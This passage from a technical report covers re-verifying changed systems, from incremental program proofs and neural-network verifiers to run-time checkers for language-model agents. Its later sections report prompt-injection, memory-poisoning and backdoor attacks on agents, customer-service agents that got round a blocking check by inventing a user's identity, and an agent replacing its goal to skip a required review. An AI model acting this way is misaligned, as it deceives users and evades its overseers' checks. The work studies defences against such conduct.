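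The tool represents a program as a tree in which small pieces of code form larger ones. After a change, it re-analyses the altered piece and updates the larger pieces that contain it, up to the root. It leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

One example is a sorting program in which the function sort calls min, and min calls swap. The swap function has a fault: it reads a value from the next item in a list without checking that there is one. Correcting this changes a single condition, and the tool does not redo its analysis of many other pieces. It does have to check min again, because swap has no contract stating what must be true before and after it runs. Sort and min have such contracts, but without one for swap, the check of min depends on the code inside swap. If swap had a contract, the check of min could rely on that instead, and a correction that kept to the contract would not require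 another check of min. This is the same condition on guarantees as in the rescue robot example.

Bianculli and colleagues tested the tool on programs of 6 to 450 lines, including versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance program. For one set of 201 programs, they added a function that calls all the others, so that the tool could not treat the parts separately. The incremental check outperformed full re-verification when programs had complete contracts. Without complete contracts, the benefit varied with the structure of the program and the position of the change. The tool was also no slower than an established one at checking a program for the first time, so a team would not lose time on the first version to save time on later ones.

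*Learning to Formulate* (2026) applies incremental checking to hardware and software designs for AI computing. Its system uses a graph to record the dependencies among definitions, assumptions, statements and proofs. When one of these changes, the system re-checks it and everything that depends on it. For a matrix-multiplication design refined in five steps, this reduced the number of queries to the logic solver from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast. The time fell less than the number of queries, so either the remaining queries were slower than average or the bookkeeping used some of the time saved. If the 40-hour check in the earlier illustration became faster by the same factor, the robot that makes one decision a second would break even after 33 days instead of 83.

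The paper also proves when such reuse is sound. The new conditions on the design must imply the old ones, so that the change only narrows what is allowed, as in Gordon's result about deletion. The assumptions about the environment must stay the same. The graph must have no cycles and must record every dependency. This last requirement is the hardest to establish for an autonomous agent. Waymo's change to its prediction software affected a feature for clearing the way for priority vehicles. A graph that lacked this connection would have marked the feature as unaffected, and the re-check would have missed the fault.

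All these methods require information about what changed. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) deals with systems whose operators may lack this information and see only that unfamiliar actions have started to appear. Its method tries to infer from the observed sequences whether a new action plays the same role for a monitor as a known one. For instance, if the inspection rover's supplier renamed "go to" as "navigate", the monitor could apply its existing rules to the new name. This inference is based on the runs observed so far, so it can help keep a monitor working but cannot extend an earlier proof to the new action. To extend the proof, the team needs a list of changes from the supplier; otherwise, it has to repeat the full check.

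## Re-checking a neural network after retraining

A complete list of changes is little help for a neural network, because retraining can alter all of its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers it uses to compute its output from its input. During training, a program adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples.

Suppose the inspection rover uses a network to find drums in its camera images, and the store starts to use drums of a new colour. The engineers add photographs of the new drums to the training data and continue training. This may shift all the weights, including those needed to recognise the old drums. A programmer who edits the detour plan can often show that other plans don't depend on the edited lines. Engineers can't easily show the same for a changed weight, because most weights affect most outputs. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) note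 in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that a change to a program often affects a small part of it, while most updates to a network alter weights across one or many layers.

AJPF's result about the rover's agent still holds after the retraining if the network outputs only percepts on the agent's list, but the team has to verify again that those percepts are correct.

### Branch and bound

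A neural network verifier needs an input region and an output property. For the rover, the region could be every image that differs from a given photograph of a drum by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property could be that the network still reports a drum. Researchers call this local robustness. The region contains far more images than anyone could test, but all are close to one photograph, so a team needs a separate check for each photograph it cares about.

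Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Most use a method called branch and bound, which depends on how the network's units work. The most common unit, a ReLU (rectified linear unit), passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If the verifier knows the sign of every unit's input, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and the largest and smallest outputs are easy to find. The difficulty comes from units whose input is positive for some images in the region and negative for others.

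The method has four steps:

1. State the input region and the output property.
2. Compute a range that is certain to contain every output for that region. It is usually wider than the true range.
3. If the whole range satisfies the property, this case is proved. If it doesn't, check whether a real input causes a violation, and if so, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, choose a unit whose sign is uncertain and split the case in two, one with the unit's input negative and one with it zero or positive. Go back to step 2 for each.

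The property holds once the verifier has proved every branch.

#### A network with two units

Let *x* be the rover's distance in metres to the right of the centre of an aisle, from −1 to 1. A tiny network computes the strength *y* of a steering correction from two units, *u* and *v*:

*u* = max(0, *x*),  *v* = max(0, −*x*),  *y* = *u* + *v*

The property is that *y* never exceeds 1.2. Each unit can reach 1, so the first bound is *y* ≤ 2, which proves nothing. It isn't a counterexample either, because an output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. The verifier therefore splits on the sign of *u*'s input:

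- If *x* ≥ 0, then *v* = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* < 0, then *u* = 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is at most 1.

Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof took three bounds. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds that would prove the property here without a split, but they still have to split on larger networks.

Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A verifier normally examines only a tiny fraction of them, because it can often prove a branch after a few splits, and one split may settle several units, as it did here. However, this is not guaranteed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known method is fast in every case.

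A verifier can also split the input region, for example by cutting the range of *x* in half. This works well for a network with five inputs but not for one that takes an image with thousands of pixels.

### Starting from the old proof's splits

In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) used parts of one proof to shorten proofs about other inputs to the same network. Other early methods reused results after the network had changed, but only for certain kinds of property or with incomplete verifiers, which can fail to settle a question. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN to reuse proofs from complete verifiers on changed networks, for a wider range of properties.

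IVAN records the old proof as a tree. The root is the whole input region, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases that the verifier proved. For the new network, IVAN starts at these leaves instead of the root and splits a leaf only if the new bound fails there.

Reusing the old tree is sound even if every weight has changed. A unit's input is either negative or not, whatever the weights are, so the leaves of the old tree still cover the whole input region. IVAN keeps only the division into cases and recomputes every bound with the new weights. An unsuitable tree can slow verification but can't produce a false proof.

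Suppose that retraining changes the steering network to

*u* = max(0, 1.1*x*),  *v* = max(0, 0.2 − 0.9*x*),  *y* = *u* + *v*

The old leaf for *x* < 0 still works, because *u* is 0 and *v* is at most 1.1. At the leaf for *x* ≥ 0, *u* can reach 1.1 and *v* can reach 0.2, so the bound is 1.3 and the proof fails. Splitting that leaf on *v* completes the proof. If *v*'s input is zero or positive, *x* is at most 0.22 and *y* stays below 0.45. If it is negative, *v* is 0 and *y* is at most 1.1. Starting from the old leaves required computing four bounds, while starting from the root would have required five.

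The saving is small because starting at the leaves skips only the cases that the verifier had to split. If every split makes two branches, slightly more than half of the cases in the tree are leaves. When the new proof needs the same tree as the old one, this kind of reuse therefore avoids computing just under half of the bounds.

IVAN saves more work by removing splits that barely improved the bound. For each split in the old proof, it measures the improvement in the branch where the bound improved less. If that improvement was too small, IVAN deletes the split and one of its two branches, and moves the other branch up to take its place. When it has to split further, it also favors units whose splits worked well before. In Ugare and colleagues' example, a network of four units, a check needs nine bounds if it starts from the root, five from the old leaves, and three from the pruned tree.

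Both versions of the network must have the same architecture, because every split in the tree refers to a particular unit. If the engineers add a layer to the rover's network, they can't reuse the old tree and have to start the verification again.

### Measured speed-ups, and the updates behind them

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on quantized networks. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, here 16 or 8, so that the network runs faster on cheap hardware. As a stress test, they also changed every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 percent. The table shows IVAN's speedup over the same kind of verifier starting from the root. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower.

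| Network | Units | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| The same, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| The same, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

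Those properties were all local robustness around single images. Ugare and colleagues also tested properties covering larger input regions, using the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each and advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. On these networks, they compared IVAN with RefineZono, a verifier that splits the input region. IVAN was 9.5 times as fast after 16-bit quantization and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit quantization.

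The paper's summary gives geometric mean speed-ups of 2.4 for the image networks and 3.8 for ACAS Xu. The ten quantization results in the table have a geometric mean of 2.2, so the 2.4 must be an average over something else, perhaps individual properties. The difference is too small to affect a plan.

Most of the gain came from a few hard properties. The largest speed-up, a factor of 43, was on a property that took 75.5 seconds to verify from the root and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, which cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. On the same network, 83 of the 100 properties gained less than 20 percent, but IVAN needed 16 seconds for all of them together. This pattern suits a team with a tight lead time, since the hard properties delay a release.

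Ugare and colleagues did not test ordinary retraining, and none of their experiments used a fine-tuned network. They argue that a random change of 2 percent in every weight alters a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning does. If they are right, it is reasonable to guess that fine-tuning the rover's network on a few new photographs would give results like those on the left of the table. Retraining from a new random start is likely to be much worse for IVAN, because unit 17 in the new network may do a completely different job from unit 17 in the old one. A split that was useful in the old proof would then be no better than an arbitrary choice.

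The 10 percent column shows that using a tree that no longer suits the network can slow verification. IVAN was slower than a fresh start on four of the five networks, and on one of them it took almost twice as long.

### Dead ends in questions about one network

Elsaleh and colleagues also call their method incremental, but they keep the weights fixed and change the verification query. When a verifier shows that no input in the region can both produce a certain combination of signs and violate the property, their method records that combination and skips it in later checks.

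This is sound if the new question refines the old one, meaning that its input region and the set of outputs that count as violations both lie within the old ones. For example, if no image within a distance of 0.1 of a photograph can produce a violation with a given combination of signs, no image within 0.05 can either.

A recorded dead end is a result about the old weights, so it may not hold after retraining. In the original steering network, *u* and *v* can never both be positive, so a verifier may skip that combination. In the retrained network, they are both 0.11 when *x* is 0.1. A verifier that relied on the old dead end would skip the inputs that now make both positive, and it could miss a violation among them. IVAN avoids this error because it reuses the list of cases but proves each one again.

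Elsaleh and colleagues added their method to an existing verifier, Marabou, and tested it on three tasks:

- For each of 1,000 images of digits, the verifier had to find the largest change in the pixels that leaves the answer the same. It does this by trying one distance after another, and each check can use dead ends from checks at larger distances. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
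- In the second task, the verifier split the input region whenever a check ran out of time. The questions came from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. The average covers the 491 questions that needed splitting and leaves out another 189 that did not, because reuse could not help with those.
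- The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to fix the network's answer for a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced dead ends that the method could reuse. For these, the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, which is hardly a gain.

This method could shorten the rover team's work on each version of the network, but nothing would carry over to the next version. A team could in principle use both methods, starting the first check of a new version from the old tree and then reusing the dead ends from that check in narrower checks of the same version. Neither paper tests this combination.

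### The size of networks that verifiers handle

The field compares its tools in an annual competition, in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related checks. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 checks on 553 networks. The networks range from about a hundred parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers) to 138 million. These are some of the benchmarks from 2026:

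| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Checks | Time limit per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Classifying sentences already turned into numbers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Classifying photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |
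| Classifying large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min on average |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet-16 checks allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units with an uncertain sign. Checks on the much smaller ACAS Xu networks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

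The input regions are often very small. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark uses a robot's indoor camera, which is close to the rover's situation. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A rover's camera moves much further between images, so a team would need an enormous number of separate proofs to cover its route.

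A benchmark on image classifiers shows how much computing time repeated checking could take. It used α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition, to check six networks trained in a special way that makes them easier to verify. Each network was checked on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. The worst network accounted for 1,433 of these, which used 398 hours, or nearly 17 days, of computing without giving an answer. A team that retrained this network every week would need three machines for the unanswered checks alone. The network classified 85.4 percent of the unaltered images correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3 percent.

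The verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and two of its benchmarks contain problems designed to expose faulty proofs. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A team that depends on a single verifier could repeat its most important proofs with an independent one, though this would add computing time to every re-check.

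### Why reuse has no general guarantee

Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree will be enough for one kind of update, in which only the last layer's weights change and the change is small. Suppose the property limits a single output, and the old proof succeeded by a margin *s*. Let *r* be the largest size that the inputs to the last layer can reach, measured as the length of a vector. The old tree still proves the property if the size of the change is at most

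*s* / *r*

In the original steering network, the last layer adds *u* and *v*, each with a weight of 1. The proof showed that *y* is at most 1, and the limit is 1.2, so *s* is 0.2. In each leaf, *r* is 1. The two weights can therefore change by up to 0.2 in total size before the verifier might need another split. This result does not cover retraining that changes earlier layers, and Ugare and colleagues leave such a bound for IVAN's full method, with pruning, to future work.

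No method of this kind is guaranteed to reduce the work of re-checking after every update. For example, a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so its proof needs no splits and the tree consists only of a root. If an update replaces the zeros with the weights of the hardest network to verify of the same architecture, the old proof doesn't help and the re-check is as hard as a first check. Real updates are rarely so extreme, but the 10 percent changes in IVAN's tests were enough to remove the benefit on most networks.

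A team that plans to retrain often should therefore allow time for a full verification, *V*, of every version, since reuse may not shorten it. If lead time matters more than computing time, the team can run a check from the old tree and a fresh check in parallel and stop when either finishes. This at most doubles the computing time and prevents an unsuitable tree from delaying the result.

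## Verifying agents whose plans are written by a language model

A large language model is a neural network far larger than the ones those verifiers handle, and a property such as "never suggests a harmful action" is hard to state as a limit on its outputs. Teams that build agents on language models therefore check the actions the model proposes, or restrict the actions available to it.

Suppose the operators of the waste store want to give the inspection rover orders in plain language, such as "find out why the reading in aisle 3 went up". Nobody can write a plan for every such order in advance, so a language model replaces the GWENDOLEN plans. The model receives the order, the latest sensor reports and a description of the available actions. It writes the next action, receives the result and repeats this until the task is done. Because the model writes the plan while the rover is working,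 AJPF has no plan to search before release.

With 12 possible actions, there are about 62 billion ten-step plans. Matching states, which keeps such numbers manageable for many BDI agents, doesn't help here, because a language model's next action can depend on all the preceding text. The model's output is also usually partly random, so the same text can produce different actions on different runs.

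Tests before release can only sample this behaviour. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, that still allows up to about 30 failures a day. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the tasks in use, and an attacker will try to give the agent tasks that don't. A failed test is more conclusive because it proves that the failure can happen, and it may be reason enough to hold back a release.

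Even this limited evidence goes out of date quickly. The supplier can change the model, the team can change the prompt, other companies can change the tools, and the agent may add to its memory after every task. The team can keep the model, prompt and tools unchanged for a while, but if memory carries over between tasks, the agent starts each one in a configuration that nobody has tested.

### Checks before, during and after execution

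Dantas and colleagues distinguish three moments at which a system can check a plan.

A check before execution can reject or correct a plan before the agent does anything irreversible, but it needs the complete plan. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 use this approach, and most of those require a finite workflow specified in advance.

Eight studies use a check that runs during execution and examines each action just before the agent carries it out, or looks a few steps ahead. The check can stop an unsafe action even when the model writes the plan during execution. It cannot examine actions that the model has yet to write, so it may let the agent start a task that cannot be finished safely.

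A check after execution examines the record of a finished run. It cannot prevent harm in that run, but the team can use it to find a missing rule before the next run. Six studies use this approach, and the other nine have no defined time for the check.

A plan can be checked before execution but after deployment. If the rover's model writes a ten-step patrol and a checker approves all ten steps before the rover moves, the check still happens at run time, and the operator has to wait for it. Only something that exists before release, such as a fixed workflow or the checker itself, can be verified at design time.

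One way to give engineers something to verify is to have the language model write a program instead of choosing one action at a time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can outlast the run that produced it, so engineers can store it, inspect it and compare it with an earlier version. They could then verify it like any other program. However, repeating tests of its physical effects after every edit takes a lot of time and computing. One system that has a model write training environments for robots takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors for a full run, because it has to train a robot controller in each environment to judge that environment. Automatic judges need less time and computing but make mistakes. In one comparison of 13 image-based detectors of failed robot tasks, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing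 would give 0.5.

### Agentproof: checking a fixed workflow

Many business agents give the language model less freedom than the rover in this example does. The developer lays out the steps as a graph, and the model only fills in the content of each step and sometimes chooses a branch. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking such graphs before release. The tool extracts the graph from code written for any of four common agent frameworks, so nobody has to build a separate model by hand.

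Some of its checks use only the shape of the graph. In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails and drafts replies, but the developer has forgotten to connect the draft step for normal emails to the send step, so those replies silently go unsent. The tool finds the step with no exit and prints the path that leads to it. To check whether a sensitive action can happen without human approval, the tool removes every human step from the graph and tests whether the action can still be reached.

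Other checks concern the order of events. For these, the tool turns each rule into an automaton, as AJPF does, and searches all reachable pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. The number of pairs can't exceed the number of steps times the number of states. The largest test case had 12 steps and 2 states, which gave 24 pairs.

This search follows every branch, whichever the model would choose, just as AJPF follows every combination of percepts on its list. The result therefore holds for any language model, and the check adds no run-time delay. For these workflows, the original argument for design-time verification applies almost unchanged. The checks of the graph's shape took 105 milliseconds for 5,000 steps, and the workflows in the tests had between 5 and 12 steps. A team can therefore repeat the whole check after every change and does not need incremental methods.

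The search is small because it ignores content. It can show that a person sees every email before the agent sends it, but it can't show that the email is accurate or that the person reads it. It also follows branches that could never occur in practice, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

The researchers wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and deliberately included faults. The tool found structural faults in 5 workflows and found that 10 had no human step, though some of those 10 may not need one. The results show that the tool can find such faults, but not how common they are in real agents.

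The rules also need careful reading. One sample rule, for approving software releases, has the form "deploy, then eventually approve", which puts the approval after the release it should authorise. As the paper defines this form, the automaton reports a violation only if a second release comes before the approval, so a workflow that releases software once and ends without approval would pass. The search with the human steps removed tests this requirement better, but it depends on recognising those steps. For one framework, the tool does this by looking for "human" in the name, so a step that rewrites text in a more human style could count as a review if its name contained that word.

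### VeriGuard: proving the checker before release

When there is no fixed workflow, a team can verify the program that approves or rejects the agent's actions. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prepare such a program before release in four steps:

1. A language model reads a safety rule in plain language and a description of the agent. It writes a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny", and a list of conditions that the function must meet.
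2. The model lists ambiguities in the rule. The user resolves them, or the system chooses the most plausible reading.
3. The system generates tests for the function, and the model corrects it until it passes.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the error report to revise the function or the conditions.

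Steps 3 and 4 stop after a set number of attempts if they have not succeeded. The statement that Nagini tries to prove has the form

{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

which means that if the conditions *C*pre hold when the function *p* starts, *p* will finish and the conditions *C*post will then hold. The proof covers every input that satisfies *C*pre.

At run time, a language model reads the agent's text before each action and extracts the values the function needs. The function then allows or denies the action. On the rover, the rule might be "do not enter an aisle while a person is there", and the function would need the name of the aisle and whether someone is in it. Nagini can prove that the function denies entry whenever the second value is "yes". If the model misreads a report and supplies "no", the function allows entry even though the proof is still valid. The moved drum caused the same kind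 of failure for the BDI agent.

The main test used ten agents in ten scenarios, such as finance and autonomous driving. The attackers hid instructions in the user's request or in tool results, planted false entries in the agent's memory, or built a hidden trigger into its planning. The table gives average percentages across these four kinds of attack.

| Language model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
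|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 61.7 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 76.5 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 48.9 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 85.1 |

The paper prints 43.1 for GPT-4.1 under attack without a defence, but the four results behind it average 48.9.

With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded on any of the four models. With three of them, the agent also completed more tasks under attack than it did without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4, it completed about 4 percentage points fewer.

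It is less clear how much the formal proof contributed. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether each action broke the rules, also stopped every attack, though the agent completed fewer tasks under it (68.3 percent using Claude Sonnet 4, against 85.1 percent under VeriGuard). When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The proof's benefit is in covering inputs that the benchmark did not contain. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence of safety. In those terms, VeriGuard offers a formal guarantee for a small function and empirical evidence for the agent as a whole.

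The number of tasks lost depends heavily on what happens after a denial. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. When only the suspicious tool call was blocked, the agent completed 44.6 percent of tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1 percent, but 11.9 percent of attacks then succeeded. Combining the last two responses gave the best results, and the table shows that version.

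Miculicich and colleagues do not report how much delay VeriGuard adds. The Python function should run quickly, but extracting its inputs requires a call to a language model, so a team would have to time that call before using VeriGuard for an agent that must respond fast.

### AgentSpec: enforcing rules at each action

The rules in *AgentSpec* are closer to ordinary code. Each has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule for a household robot has the trigger "pour", the condition that the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, and the response "stop". If a user tells the robot to fill a mug and pour it over a laptop, the robot may pick up the mug, but the rule stops it before it pours. Other responses are to ask a person, carry out a specified action instead, or have the language model reconsider. The software checks the rules before each action, after each result and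 when the agent finishes.

One test used an agent that writes and runs code. The researchers gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The paper's summary gives over 90 percent, which fits if one leaves out two categories where the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 91 percent of the remaining 364 programs. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities.

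In this test, a person inspected each flagged program. The researchers played that role and allowed 58 of the 333 as harmless. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The results therefore show that the rules can catch known dangers, but provide little evidence about new ones.

The rules stopped the household robot from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, it completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, a relative drop of about 7 percent. Enforcing the rules usually adds a delay of only a few milliseconds.

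An agent may fail to finish its task safely even when checks block its unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which the checks blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When a check blocked one route, the agents tried another unsafe one, for example by inventing a user's identity to get past a login. Dantas and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks the verifier tax, and they rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it rests on one study. By contrast, in a different system that makes the model replace a forbidden action with a permitted one, the share of tasks completed with GPT-5 rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. These results suggest that a team should count tasks completed safely as well as actions blocked.

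### What a small fixed checker restores

Suppose the rover's checker receives the requested action and three yes-or-no facts: whether the destination is clear of drums, whether the battery is sufficient for the return, and whether a person is in the aisle. With 12 possible actions there are 12 × 8 = 96 cases, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. If the checker gives the right answer in every case, the rover drives only to waypoints reported as clear, whatever the language model writes. The team can replace the model or rewrite its prompt without repeating these tests. For the same reason, the proof for a Simplex controller still holds when engineers retrain the network it supervises.

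This restores the premise of a fixed design, since the part that the team verified stays the same when the rest of the agent changes. It does not restore the conclusion that verification adds nothing to the running time, because the checker now runs with the agent. The computing cost for each decision is

*V* / *D* + *m*

where *V* now covers only the checker, *D* counts the decisions until its rules change, and *m* is still the time for one run-time check. Suppose a larger checker takes an hour to verify, its rules change twice a year and the agent makes a decision every ten seconds. Then *V*/*D* is 2.3 milliseconds. If the team had to verify the checker again with each new model, and a new model arrived every 60 days, it would be 6.9 milliseconds. A language model often takes seconds to write an action, so either figure is small, and so is *m* if the checker is ordinary code.

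Such a checker can check only the actions that pass through it. If a supplier gives the agent a new way to operate desktop programs, the agent may be able to do something that no rule covers. The checker also depends on the facts it receives being correct, and it cannot detect harm that results from a combination of permitted actions unless it keeps track of them.

Someone therefore has to keep the rules current, and the effect of an outdated rule depends on how it is written. The rule about pouring lists permitted targets, so the robot will refuse to water a new houseplant until someone adds it to the list. Another AgentSpec condition checks for destructive commands, such as the one that deletes files. If a new tool deletes files with a different command, the condition will miss it until someone adds that command. Where harm would be serious, a list of permitted actions is the better choice,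 because when it is out of date it blocks useful work, which people will soon notice, rather than letting a harmful action through.

The operators of the store know what distance the rover must keep from the drums, and the engineers know which actions its software offers. A practical way to divide the work is for the operators to approve each rule and the engineers to block every new action until an approved rule covers it.

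Language models can help to write rules, but a person still needs to review them. In the tests of AgentSpec, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the household robot with a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent, so most of their alarms were correct but they missed 29 percent of the hazards. Dantas and colleagues report a similar weakness when GPT-4o translated planning tasks into a formal language. The syntax was valid in 96.1 percent of cases, but the meaning was right in only 24.8 percent. Newer models may do better, but a rule can still look correct and forbid the wrong thing, and the verifier will then prove that the checker enforces the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for VeriGuard, whose guarantee depends on a user confirming the conditions that the model wrote.

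### Checking plans that change during a task

A checker can also examine a whole plan while the language model is still working on it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, do this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and has it state the plan it has reached so far. A standard plan validator then checks that plan against a formal description of the task:

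- If the plan is safe and reaches the goal, the system stops the model and uses the plan.
- If it is safe but incomplete, the model continues.
- If it breaks a rule, the system tells the model which step failed, and after repeated failures it asks for a new plan.

Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes reach a valid plan and then reason their way to an invalid one. Their method prevents this by stopping the model once it has a valid plan, and they report a higher success rate than with a single uninterrupted attempt. When combined with a method that sends finished plans back for correction, it also reduced the amount of text the model had to write. Verification during operation can therefore save time in some cases. The validator stays the same when the model changes. Its guarantee covers only the formal description of the task, so it does not cover errors in perception or anything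 the description omits.

Long tasks raise a further problem because the agent keeps changing its own goals. In October 2026, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, gave the example of an agent that has to diagnose a failed software release. It may select a new version of the software, and it may direct customers to the selected version. It must not direct customers to a version that nobody has reviewed. Two plans begin in the same way:

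1. Select the unreviewed version, record a review, direct customers to it.
2. Select the unreviewed version, direct customers to it.

Both plans end with the same permitted action, but the second plan is forbidden. A checker that looks at each action separately has to treat that final action the same way in both plans, so it either blocks the good plan or allows the bad one. A checker that keeps a record of earlier actions can distinguish the two plans.

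Zhu and Wang go further and check each change to the agent's goals before the agent acts on it. A person or a trusted service first approves a formal contract that states the permitted sequences of actions, the resources the agent may use and the conditions for finishing. To add a subgoal, replace one or hand it to another agent, the agent must submit the remaining steps in the same formal terms. The checker allows the change only if the goals above the new subgoal, up to the original contract, already permit everything it permits. In the second plan, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and leaves out the review, and the checker rejects this before customers reach the new version. The agent's explanation in ordinary language has no effect on the decision. If the policy or the relevant facts change, the agent must get permission again. The system also checks every action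 again as it takes effect.

The evaluation used 48 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and one in which the agent's goals drift beyond the contract. The method allowed no forbidden state in the 48 drifting cases and completed all 48 harmless ones. A strong alternative with access to the full history of actions and the proposed next steps stopped every forbidden sequence, but it let through 11 cases with other problems, such as out-of-date information or the use of resources. The tasks all come from a small formal world, and the proofs assume that every relevant action passes through the checker and that the contract describes it correctly. An order such as "find out why the reading went up" must first be translated into a contract, and language models make many mistakes in that step.

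For an ordinary change, this method checks only the path from the changed subgoal up to the contract. Checking the whole plan again after each change is simpler, and a team should try that first. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. If the agent revises a 30-step plan ten times and checking a step takes a millisecond, the re-checks take 0.3 seconds in total, probably less than the model needs to write one revision. Checking everything also avoids the risk of missing a dependency. Zhu and Wang timed their method on a small model and do not claim that the results predict its performance in a large deployment, so a team can't assume that the partial check will be faster for its own agent.

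If two agents working in parallel carry out five actions each, the actions can occur in 252 different orders. With three agents, there are 756,756. If the safety of the result depends on the order, a complete re-check may have to consider all of them after every change. Zhu and Wang limit this work by comparing orders only when the agent asks to combine the results of separate subgoals. If the checker can't finish within its limits, it returns "indeterminate" and the change does not go ahead. This is safe as long as the agent can wait, but anyone who can make the plans complicated enough can stop the agent from working.

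## Getting a changed agent approved again

Even when re-checking a changed agent takes only minutes, an outside body may have to accept the evidence before the team can use the agent, in fields such as medicine and road transport. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body determining that a system complies with regulations, and describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. They also considered it impossible at the time to turn the written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. A reviewer therefore has to follow the reasoning that connects a successful AJPF run to a requirement in a standard.

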